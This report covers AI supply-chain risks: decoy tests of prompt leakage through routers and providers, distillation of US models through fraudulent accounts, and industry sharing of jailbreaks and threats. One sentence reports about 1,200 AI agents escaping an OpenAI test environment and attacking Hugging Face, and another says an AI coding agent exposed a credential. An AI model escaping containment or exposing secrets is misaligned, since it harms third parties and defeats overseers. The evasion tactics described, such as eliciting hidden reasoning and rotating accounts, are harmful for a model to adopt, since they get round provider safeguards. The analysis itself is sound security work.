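Companies that use AI models through other firms rarely learn what happens to their prompts. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, used decoys to test this. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), he reported that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen, and some services had ignored a customer's request not to store data.

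From July to November 2026, the team sent nearly two million requests to AI services. It added decoy secrets that existed nowhere else, which security researchers call canaries, such as a web address, a fake login, a link to a private code repository, or a key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so if anybody later used it, he knew which request had leaked and where he had sent it.

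Finding out who had leaked it was harder, because a request may pass through several companies. A router such as OpenRouter offers customers many models through one account and forwards each request to a provider that runs the model. That provider may forward it again, and every company that handles the request can read the text. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages and how services fetched images. Hundreds of these routes included a system the team could not identify. To find out which resellers were responsible, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which secrets were later used.

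At least three hosting providers had suffered breaches. In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and added their own users so they could return. The provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model processed them, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying traffic at the point where it entered the provider's systems. Real customers' prompts passed through the same point, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. None of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos got in touch.

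Some resellers had read customers' prompts without breaking into anything. They stored the prompts using ordinary logging features, and people with access to the stored prompts then tried the decoy credentials.

The test also cast doubt on "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider should not routinely store prompts or responses once it has processed them. Systems belonging to a Chinese developer, which Moore later identified to Reuters as MiniMax, opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports his finding that this happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently.

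MiniMax said that a security system had collected links from messages and opened some of them to check for threats. It said that it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links, and had found no evidence that anyone outside the company had received customers' conversations. This could explain why a server in Singapore repeatedly opened links two or three days after the team sent them, but not why one link appeared weeks later in a workplace chat, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. MiniMax's public statement addressed neither that incident nor the attempts to download private code mentioned in requests to its models.

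Several other companies published explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarised:

| Company | What went wrong, by its own account | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential that opened a store of customers' prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests to a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
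| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |

These notices support Moore's findings, which matters because Dragos sells security products and gains from alarming results. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the stolen samples included five of the researchers' decoys. Together AI had collected the samples with authorisation for routine software testing. Novita's customers may have chosen an American host partly to keep their data away from the model's developer, but a configuration mistake sent the data to that developer for more than five months.

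OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the findings showed no breach of the router itself. The company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label, in some cases only as a precaution, from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model). It is also adapting Moore's method to test providers continually. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the company had not named the three removed providers by 1 December. ENTER.CO assumed they were the three in the table.

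The test can't measure how common such leaks are. It detects a leak only if someone uses a decoy, so it would miss a company that quietly stored prompts or trained a model on them, and the true number of leaks could be much higher than the test found. However, an opened link doesn't necessarily mean that a person read the prompt, since automatic scanners open links too. The 200 stolen keys amount to about one in 10,000 of the requests, but the risk was far greater for customers whose traffic went through the breached host, and may have been zero for those who used a different one.

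The AWS thieves were looking for keys, which are also easier to search for than a training method. Keys have a recognisable format, so a program can find and test thousands of them without understanding the surrounding text. Someone who wanted algorithmic insights would have to read the prompts or get a model to search them. The experiment shows that intruders had access to text that could contain such insights, but it included no decoy to reveal whether anyone was looking for them.

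### Ideas typed into another company's AI

The provider may also be the user's competitor. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a woman who represented herself claimed that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed while using its public AI tool and built them into its products. A federal court in California dismissed the case on 5 January 2026 and barred her from bringing it again. US trade secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. According to Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim based on information developed*, the court reasoned that she had voluntarily disclosed her ideas to OpenAI by developing them in the tool, and that OpenAI had no duty to keep them confidential.

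She argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of the tool's output, but the court held that owning information is different from keeping it secret. It also held that she had consented to the disclosure whether or not the terms were enforceable as a contract.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and the judge made it before either side had to produce evidence, so nobody established whether OpenAI had used her ideas. It also did not address business accounts whose terms promise confidentiality. Still, a company could lose protection for a secret because one employee pasted it into a personal account. The same argument could be used against an AI developer whose engineers use a rival's coding assistant.

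A later dispute concerns whether OpenAI drew on unpublished mathematical work. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had unpublished work on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported the dispute that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had entered into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

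The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. A researcher can hear that two colleagues are making progress with a method without seeing their work, and that hint may be enough to lead a capable team to the method. Buckmaster's account of how OpenAI came to the method requires only such a hint. A model that finished training before Buckmaster typed the prompts cannot have learned from them, but an employee could in principle have read them, and only OpenAI has the records that would show whether anyone did. Similar methods would not prove copying, since two groups working on the same famous problem may arrive at the same method independently.

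Trade secret law would help little even if Buckmaster were right, because the dispute is about credit. A contract that barred OpenAI from training on the prompts and limited who could read them would have made one suspicion easier to dismiss, but it would not have stopped information from spreading by word of mouth.

### What the available controls would have stopped

Splitting work between vendors limits what any one breach can expose. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a breach each year. A developer that uses one vendor has a 5% chance of having all its shared material exposed. If it divides the work equally among four, the chance that at least one has a breach is about 19%, but each breach exposes only a quarter of the material. The average amount exposed is the same. Splitting is worthwhile when the pieces are worth much less apart than together, for example if one vendor writes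 the tasks and another has the rubric.

The calculation also treats breaches as independent, but LiteLLM was present in an estimated 36% of cloud environments, so one malicious release could have hit several vendors at once. Splitting would have reduced what Meta had at stake at Mercor without preventing the breach.

Disguised project names hide the client's identity from someone who sees only a title. Scale AI used them, but contractors told Business Insider that they could still tell which company they were working for, and some documents carried a client's logo. At Mercor, code names might have slowed a thief who was sorting files by client, but they would not have hidden the instructions, and a thief can use a rubric without knowing which client it came from. Code names also would not have helped in the Dragos test, where the sensitive material was in the text of the prompts.

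Contract terms work best with companies that intend to keep their word. A duty of confidentiality, a ban on training and a limit on storage might have given Trinidad the legal footing she lacked. Such terms do not automatically extend to the next company in the chain. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Novita's routing error sent prompts beyond the provider customers had chosen, regardless of their settings.

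The most useful contract term against theft is probably a duty to delete data, as long as the vendor complies. Mercor could not have lost the instructions for a finished project if it had deleted them, and the intruder at Together AI took samples that the company had stored for testing. Deletion does not protect against attackers who copy traffic as it arrives, as they did at the provider that lost the AWS keys.

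Vendor audits can find lasting weaknesses, such as the LiteLLM master key that stayed valid for five months after its publication, but they are much less likely to catch an attack that lasts 40 minutes. However, an auditor can check whether a vendor waits a few days before installing new releases, which would have avoided both malicious versions in March. A vendor that waits would also receive security fixes late, unless it made exceptions for them. RAND's graded security levels for algorithmic insights also include supply-chain measures.

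Audits can also miss the processes that attackers target. VentureBeat counted four supply-chain incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta within 50 days and found that the usual evaluations of AI systems did not cover how companies release software. In one incident, attackers took over the genuine release process, so their malicious packages carried valid certificates of where they had been built. A client may also be unable to insist on an inspection. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that end users may lack the contractual power to make demands of suppliers further up the chain, or the technical means to see what those suppliers do.

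Traceable decoys detect theft without preventing it. If a thief tries each stolen key independently with probability *q*, *m* planted keys raise an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With a 10% chance for each key, five decoys detect the theft 41% of the time and 20 detect it 88% of the time. A thief who recognises one decoy may avoid the rest, so decoys should look like real keys. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to stored models.

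Decoys might have helped Mercor's clients find out in April whether their material had leaked. If a developer had put a unique link in its instructions, someone opening the link after the breach would have been evidence of a leak, though an unopened link would not have ruled one out. The developer could also have given each vendor slightly different wording, so that a copy offered for sale would reveal which vendor it came from. Neither technique detects a competitor who reads a rubric and remembers the idea. Filters that remove passwords from prompts are similarly limited, because a description of a training method has no standard format for them to recognise.

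Self-hosting means running a model on computers that the user controls. It would have kept prompts away from the resellers, the breached hosts and MiniMax, and Moore recommends it where possible. But it is expensive, and a company without its own models has to use an open-weight one, which will usually be some months behind the best. The company also has to secure the system itself, as the head of a security vendor warns in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026). Intruder, a security firm that scanned a million exposed AI systems, found that the rush to deploy tools was undoing secure practices.

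Self-hosting doesn't remove the need for contractors, who have to read a task before they can do it. But a developer can run the contractors' workspace on its own computers and let them view material there without downloading it. This would have kept the files out of Mercor's systems. Contractors could still photograph their screens or discuss the work on Slack, and a developer that used LiteLLM in its own workspace could have installed the same malicious release.

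## Distillation of US models through customer access, 2026

A developer can keep its model's weights, code and training instructions secret, but it has to let customers use the model in order to sell it. A competitor that collects enough of the model's answers can train its own model to give similar ones. In 2026 American developers and the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing this covertly and on a very large scale.

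### How one model learns from another's answers

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The distiller writes prompts in an area where it wants the student to improve, such as debugging software, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It discards bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains the student on the rest. For each prompt *x* and remaining answer *y*, training raises *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the student writes that answer. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at prompts it was not trained on.

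A company that distils its own model can train the student model on the probabilities the teacher model calculates for every possible next word, as well as on the finished text. If the teacher gives "big" 60% and "large" 35%, the student learns from a single example that either word fits. Outside customers usually see only the word the teacher chose, so a student trained on their data needs more examples to learn the same thing.

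Distillation copies the teacher model's behaviour but not its code, architecture or training recipe. Unlike someone who has stolen a training method, a distiller has to query the teacher again whenever it improves.

Customers can also learn from a model in other ways. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model, Claude, to grade answers against rubrics, producing scores for reinforcement learning. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports a further accusation, that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and to research model architectures. This is closer to engineering help than to distillation, and a filter that looks for bulk collection of answers would probably miss it.

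The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission, not over distillation itself. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. DeepSeek, for instance, trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples generated with its own larger models, and one of them did better than the same small model trained by reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's terms, however, forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, supports legitimate distillation but condemns "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

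US law on the contested kind of distillation is unsettled. The lawyer Tishler (2026) explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that trade secret law allows anyone to buy a product and study it to build a rival, and a distiller can argue that it did exactly that. Against this, she cites a case in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held that collecting them this way could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. No court had ruled on distillation when she wrote in May, and she considered it an open question whether breaking a provider's terms makes the collection improper.

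### What American companies and officials allege

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused at least seven Chinese companies and gave much higher figures. The table shows the main campaigns as Anthropic described them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was collecting | Disclosed |
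|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | February |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Written reasoning | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | Written reasoning, answers to its own customers' requests | September |
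| DeepSeek | Over 12 million in 14 days of July | Answers to its own customers' requests | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, June to July | Written reasoning | September |

In the February cases, Anthropic linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

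The September report alleges that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and that DeepSeek did something similar. This would have given both companies realistic prompts without any effort, but it would also have sent their customers' text to a competitor. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic found sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies in some of the exchanges.

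In a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. The memo suggested that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not eliminated it, according to Taipei Times (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* includes Google among the companies that disclosed large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities. On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. The agencies concluded that the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

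The most specific government accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Moonshot said K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) described as the most advanced widely available model at the time. About a week later, Kratsios announced that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, and had used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

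### The replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported the February accusations. Moonshot later told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation about K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that in private meetings in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, without making any concrete commitment.

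Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai set out the fullest criticism in *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accusing the United States of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained early chatbots on data from OpenAI's models without anyone calling it theft. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor promoted its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, until developers noticed the name in the software's responses.

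The Cursor example is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use. Elon Musk provided a better example when he admitted in a California court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. His testimony makes it hard to argue that only Chinese companies distil models without authorisation, but it does not rebut the complaint about thousands of fraudulent accounts.

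### How firm the evidence is

Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company holds the logs, so outsiders cannot check how it attributed the accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since cheap open models threaten its revenue, as Alberto points out in *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*. Its February post uses the accusations to argue for keeping export controls on chips. The totals also depend on how much a company has detected so far. In June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at 28 million responses, which is less than a fifth of the September figure.

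Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In November a person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that the company was distilling American models. The practice is therefore likely to be common, even if some of Anthropic's numbers are wrong.

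The claim about K3 and Fable is much less secure. Kratsios published no evidence for it. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's systems. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 learned from text Claude had written, but that text could have come from an older Claude model or from conversations that other people had posted online.

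Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) doesn't settle the matter either. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the closely related Mythos models. That case could be Moonshot's, which would support the White House, or Zhipu's, since Infobae says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities before giving up and turning to an older model.

A distilled model may outscore any one of its teachers at particular tasks, because its developer can discard the teachers' mistakes, combine several teachers and then continue with reinforcement learning. Some people dismissed the accusation because K3 scored higher than Fable on a few tests, but those scores don't rule out distillation. Moonshot's explanation doesn't rule it out either, because a company can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers.

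### What distillation adds to a follower's own research

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. The security agencies went further in their warning, which CyberScoop quoted, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Just Security favours sanctions but says the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular company.

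DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its small models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have been a modest addition to a collection of that size, while Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples in it. But exchanges and examples are not equivalent, because a model writing software may need hundreds of exchanges to finish one task, and the distiller will throw away many of the results.

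Distillation helps most in post-training, the late stage of training that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), contrasts this stage with pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and needs huge amounts of computing power. He expects measures against distillation to slow intermediate releases that depend on post-training, and limits on computing power to hold back the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

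The Fudan scholars also defend Chinese research by arguing that customers cannot copy an architecture from a model's answers, and that DeepSeek developed important efficiency techniques of its own, including new ways for a model to process long texts. They are right that distillation doesn't explain those techniques. But an efficient architecture mainly lets a developer get more out of its chips. The developer still has to teach the model to write software or use tools, and Anthropic says the distillers concentrated on those skills.

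The best evidence that distillation is valuable is that Chinese developers reportedly slowed down when it became harder. According to a November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, one person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for delaying its flagship GLM-5.5. Another person said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Both sources are anonymous, and neither said how long a delay the safeguards caused. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres threatened further delays. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 the week of the report, and says a new design allows it to match models around three or four times its size.

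This evidence supports the view that distillation saves Chinese developers a good deal of post-training work. It is too thin to confirm an estimate as exact as the Institute for Progress's, which is that distillation removes half of America's 13-month lead. Distillation's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the developers' own work, since a student model with a better architecture and more pretraining will learn more from the same answers.

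### Bans, identity checks and monitoring

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Distillers get round the ban through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. In May, in a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic closed the accounts of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and its operator returned within days.

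Identity checks make new accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them in its programmes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, which the resellers had exploited most often. A distiller with fewer accounts has to send more requests through each one and is therefore easier to spot.

In the February cases, 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, about 670 each, or seven a day if the campaigns lasted three months. A busy programmer could easily send more. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous. At its peak, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, around 850 each, and every request contained the same instruction.

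Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. Some rival developers have also begun to pool what they find. But much of this would have failed against Moonshot, which forwarded its customers' requests. It sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account, and real people had written them for ordinary purposes. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes an even harder case, in which developers buy records of conversations from legitimate users, so the distiller has no account for the provider to close.

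Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. The biology platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what its customers were asking. A provider that deletes prompts immediately can still examine them as they arrive, but it cannot review months of past traffic after discovering a new kind of attack.

### Withholding reasoning

A reasoning model's written working is especially useful to a distiller because it shows the student model each step toward an answer. Providers can hide this working, as OpenAI did with o1.

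Distillers have found several ways round this. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can learn from any sound reasoning. Alibaba used its fixed instruction to get Claude to set out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot allegedly used what Anthropic calls a replay attack across sessions to get past protections on the hidden text. OpenAI says it stopped a similar attempt on its own models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

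Even when hiding a model's reasoning prevents distillation, customers find it harder to trace errors in its answers, and outside safety researchers lose a way to check whether the model is working toward something its final answer conceals.

### Release to trusted partners first

A developer can also limit a new model to a few known organisations. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, on which it based Fable 5, to companies in its Glasswing programme, which helps makers of critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses in their software. The main purpose is to let defenders act before attackers have the same abilities. The restriction also keeps the model from people who would distil it, and a few dozen known customers are much easier to monitor than millions of anonymous ones.

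This protection lasts only until general release. Suppose partners get a model four months before everyone else, and a distiller needs three months to collect answers and train on them. The distilled copy then appears seven months after the partners got access, but only three months after ordinary customers did. The partners gain time to fix their software, but the developer's lead in the open market stays the same. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that distillers start soon after release.

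Criminals can also steal a partner's access. In one case Anthropic describes, they stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks. A developer could limit the damage by capping how many requests each partner may send, although a low cap would also restrict the partner's own work.

### Why one developer's restraint is not enough

If a developer withholds its model, a distiller can use the next best one on sale, so the restriction sets the distiller back by roughly the gap between the two. If the best substitute is three months behind, withholding the strongest model delays the distiller by about three months at most, and if a rival sells an equally good model, the delay is almost zero.

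Distillers already substitute one model for another. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Zhipu retreated from Fable to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, so a developer that protects only its newest model may still be selling access to another that is useful for distillation. Developers cannot monitor the distillation of an open-weight model, because distillers can run it privately, and they can also see all of its output probabilities as well as the text.

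Blocking most distillers doesn't help much if one that gets through publishes its results. Just Security cites an analysis of the Chinese industry which found that a few laboratories extract abilities and release open-weight models, from which other companies adopt them. Banning particular companies does little to stop this spread. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless advanced a bill in April to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Just Security supports the approach but warns that sanctions would require American cloud companies to screen their customers and raise difficult questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

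The other controls also burden honest users. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A complete regional ban would stop the civilian research along with the rest.

Researchers elsewhere may also be mistaken for distillers. Tishler notes that a company checking its own model against a competitor's sends large numbers of structured prompts and saves the answers, just as a distiller does. An outside evaluator testing a model for dangerous behaviour does the same. Anthropic argues that only programmes for verified users can safely offer powerful abilities in advanced biology. Similar programmes could exempt evaluators from limits meant for distillers, but a university laboratory would qualify much more easily than an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

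## Sharing between competitors: the Frontier Model Forum agreement

A developer that finds a weakness in its model has good reason to suspect that its competitors' models share it. To warn them, it has to give technical knowledge to the companies best placed to profit from it. Six American companies have had an agreement for sharing such knowledge since March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed it as members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI.

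### What the six companies share

The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information, all related to large risks to national security and public safety.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) |
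| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of their activity |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and detecting intruders. A member may also use the information to develop its models, for example by generating training data that corrects a known safety gap. Such training can make a model both safer and more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, so a recipient could gain commercially without breaking the rule.

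In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for biology and computer security prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) adds that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation.

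Outsiders can check very little of this because the agreement is not public. They cannot see whether members must share what they find, how many employees at each company may read the shared information, or what happens to a member that misuses it. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but describes none of them and gives no figures. One company might be supplying nearly everything while the others only read. The Forum could publish a yearly count of the items shared and the fixes that followed with almost no benefit to attackers, although publishing the jailbreaks themselves would defeat the purpose of the exchange.

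Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers, which would protect more models but expose the information to more people. By Conjecture's arithmetic, if five people at each company read a report and each has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, adding four companies to the six lowers the chance that everyone keeps it secret from 74% to 61%.

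### Information sharing and incident reporting

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and every participant both gives and receives information. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority, usually because the law requires it, after an event that meets a set threshold of seriousness. Incident response means containing the damage.

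An accident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping the agents would be response, notifying a regulator would be reporting, and telling Anthropic how the agents escaped would be information sharing.

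The distinction matters for leakage because the recipients need different details. A regulator may need to know who was harmed and how badly, while a competitor needs to know about the flaw but not the victims' names. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to new reporting duties.

It favours voluntary channels for near misses and other minor events. The practical case for this is sound, because too many minor reports can obscure the serious ones. Voluntary reporting also suits the Forum's members, who would decide for themselves whether to tell anyone else about a near miss.

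### How a leak from each category could do harm

A leaked collection of jailbreaks is more dangerous than a single one, because an attacker who studies hundreds of them can see what they have in common and devise new ones after developers have blocked the originals.

Information about threats is useful to the attackers it describes. A distiller who learns that he was caught because his accounts used the same payment details will use different ones next time. Threat reports may also contain customers' prompts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies fighting distillation exchange "hashed" prompts, among other things. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt will calculate the same code, so they can discover the match without showing each other the text. However, an ordinary hash finds only exact copies,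 because changing a single word produces a different code.

News of a capability is an idea hazard, as it was with GPT-3 and o1, and a private warning could give competitors that news months before the model's release. Members can reduce the risk by exchanging a test for a dangerous ability without revealing whose model passed it. Even then, a developer that suddenly circulates a much harder test gives the impression that the old one has become too easy for its own model.

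### When a warning helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge whether disclosing knowledge will do more to cause misuse or to prevent it. The paper is about publishing research, but its method also applies to private sharing because it compares disclosures by what is revealed, to whom and when.

The danger from attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another, and on whether they can understand and apply it. Attackers gain most from a disclosure when they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The benefit to defenders also depends on what they already know and can use. It is greater if disclosure leads more people to work on a solution, if an effective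 solution exists, and if it can reach everyone who needs it at reasonable cost.

Suppose one member of the Forum discovers a jailbreak that works on all six members' models. Each company needs 14 days to fix its model once it knows about the jailbreak, and attackers will discover it on their own on day 60. If the finder stays silent, the other five companies learn of the jailbreak when the attacks begin and remain exposed until day 74, a total of 70 model-days (five models for 14 days each). If the finder warns them and the warning doesn't leak, all six are safe by day 14. If the warning leaks immediately, all six are exposed for 14 days, a total of 84 model-days.

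The next table compares this with a jailbreak that nobody can fix, counting exposure over the first 180 days.

| What happens | Fix takes 14 days | No fix exists |
|---|---|---|
| The finder tells nobody | 70 model-days | 720 model-days |
| The finder warns the other members and nothing leaks | 0 | 720 |
| The warning leaks at once, or the finder publishes it | 84 | 1,080 |

If a fix is available, a private warning reduces expected exposure unless the chance of an immediate leak is above 83% (70 ÷ 84). A later leak does less harm, and after day 14 it does none, so members need to keep the secret for only two weeks. If there is no fix, the warning doesn't reduce exposure, and a leak gives attackers a 60-day head start.

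Ordinary software flaws usually belong in the first column. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. They contrast this with the 2003 discovery of a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. That flaw was much harder to fix widely because replacing locks is expensive.

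A jailbreak falls between the two. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every customer at once. But the change may block only one form of attack and leave the underlying weakness, so that a small variation still works. If the model has open weights, nobody can force its users to install a fix.

An attacker may need only one vulnerable model, a problem that counting model-days understates. If a seventh developer outside the Forum never hears the warning, attackers can use its model however quickly the six members act. This is a good argument for wider membership, at least for vulnerabilities with a fix.

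The calculation also depends on attackers finding the jailbreak. If they never did, silence would do no harm. People who favour disclosure often assume that discovery is easy, and sometimes they can prove it. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers' own discoveries matter, but they reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow.

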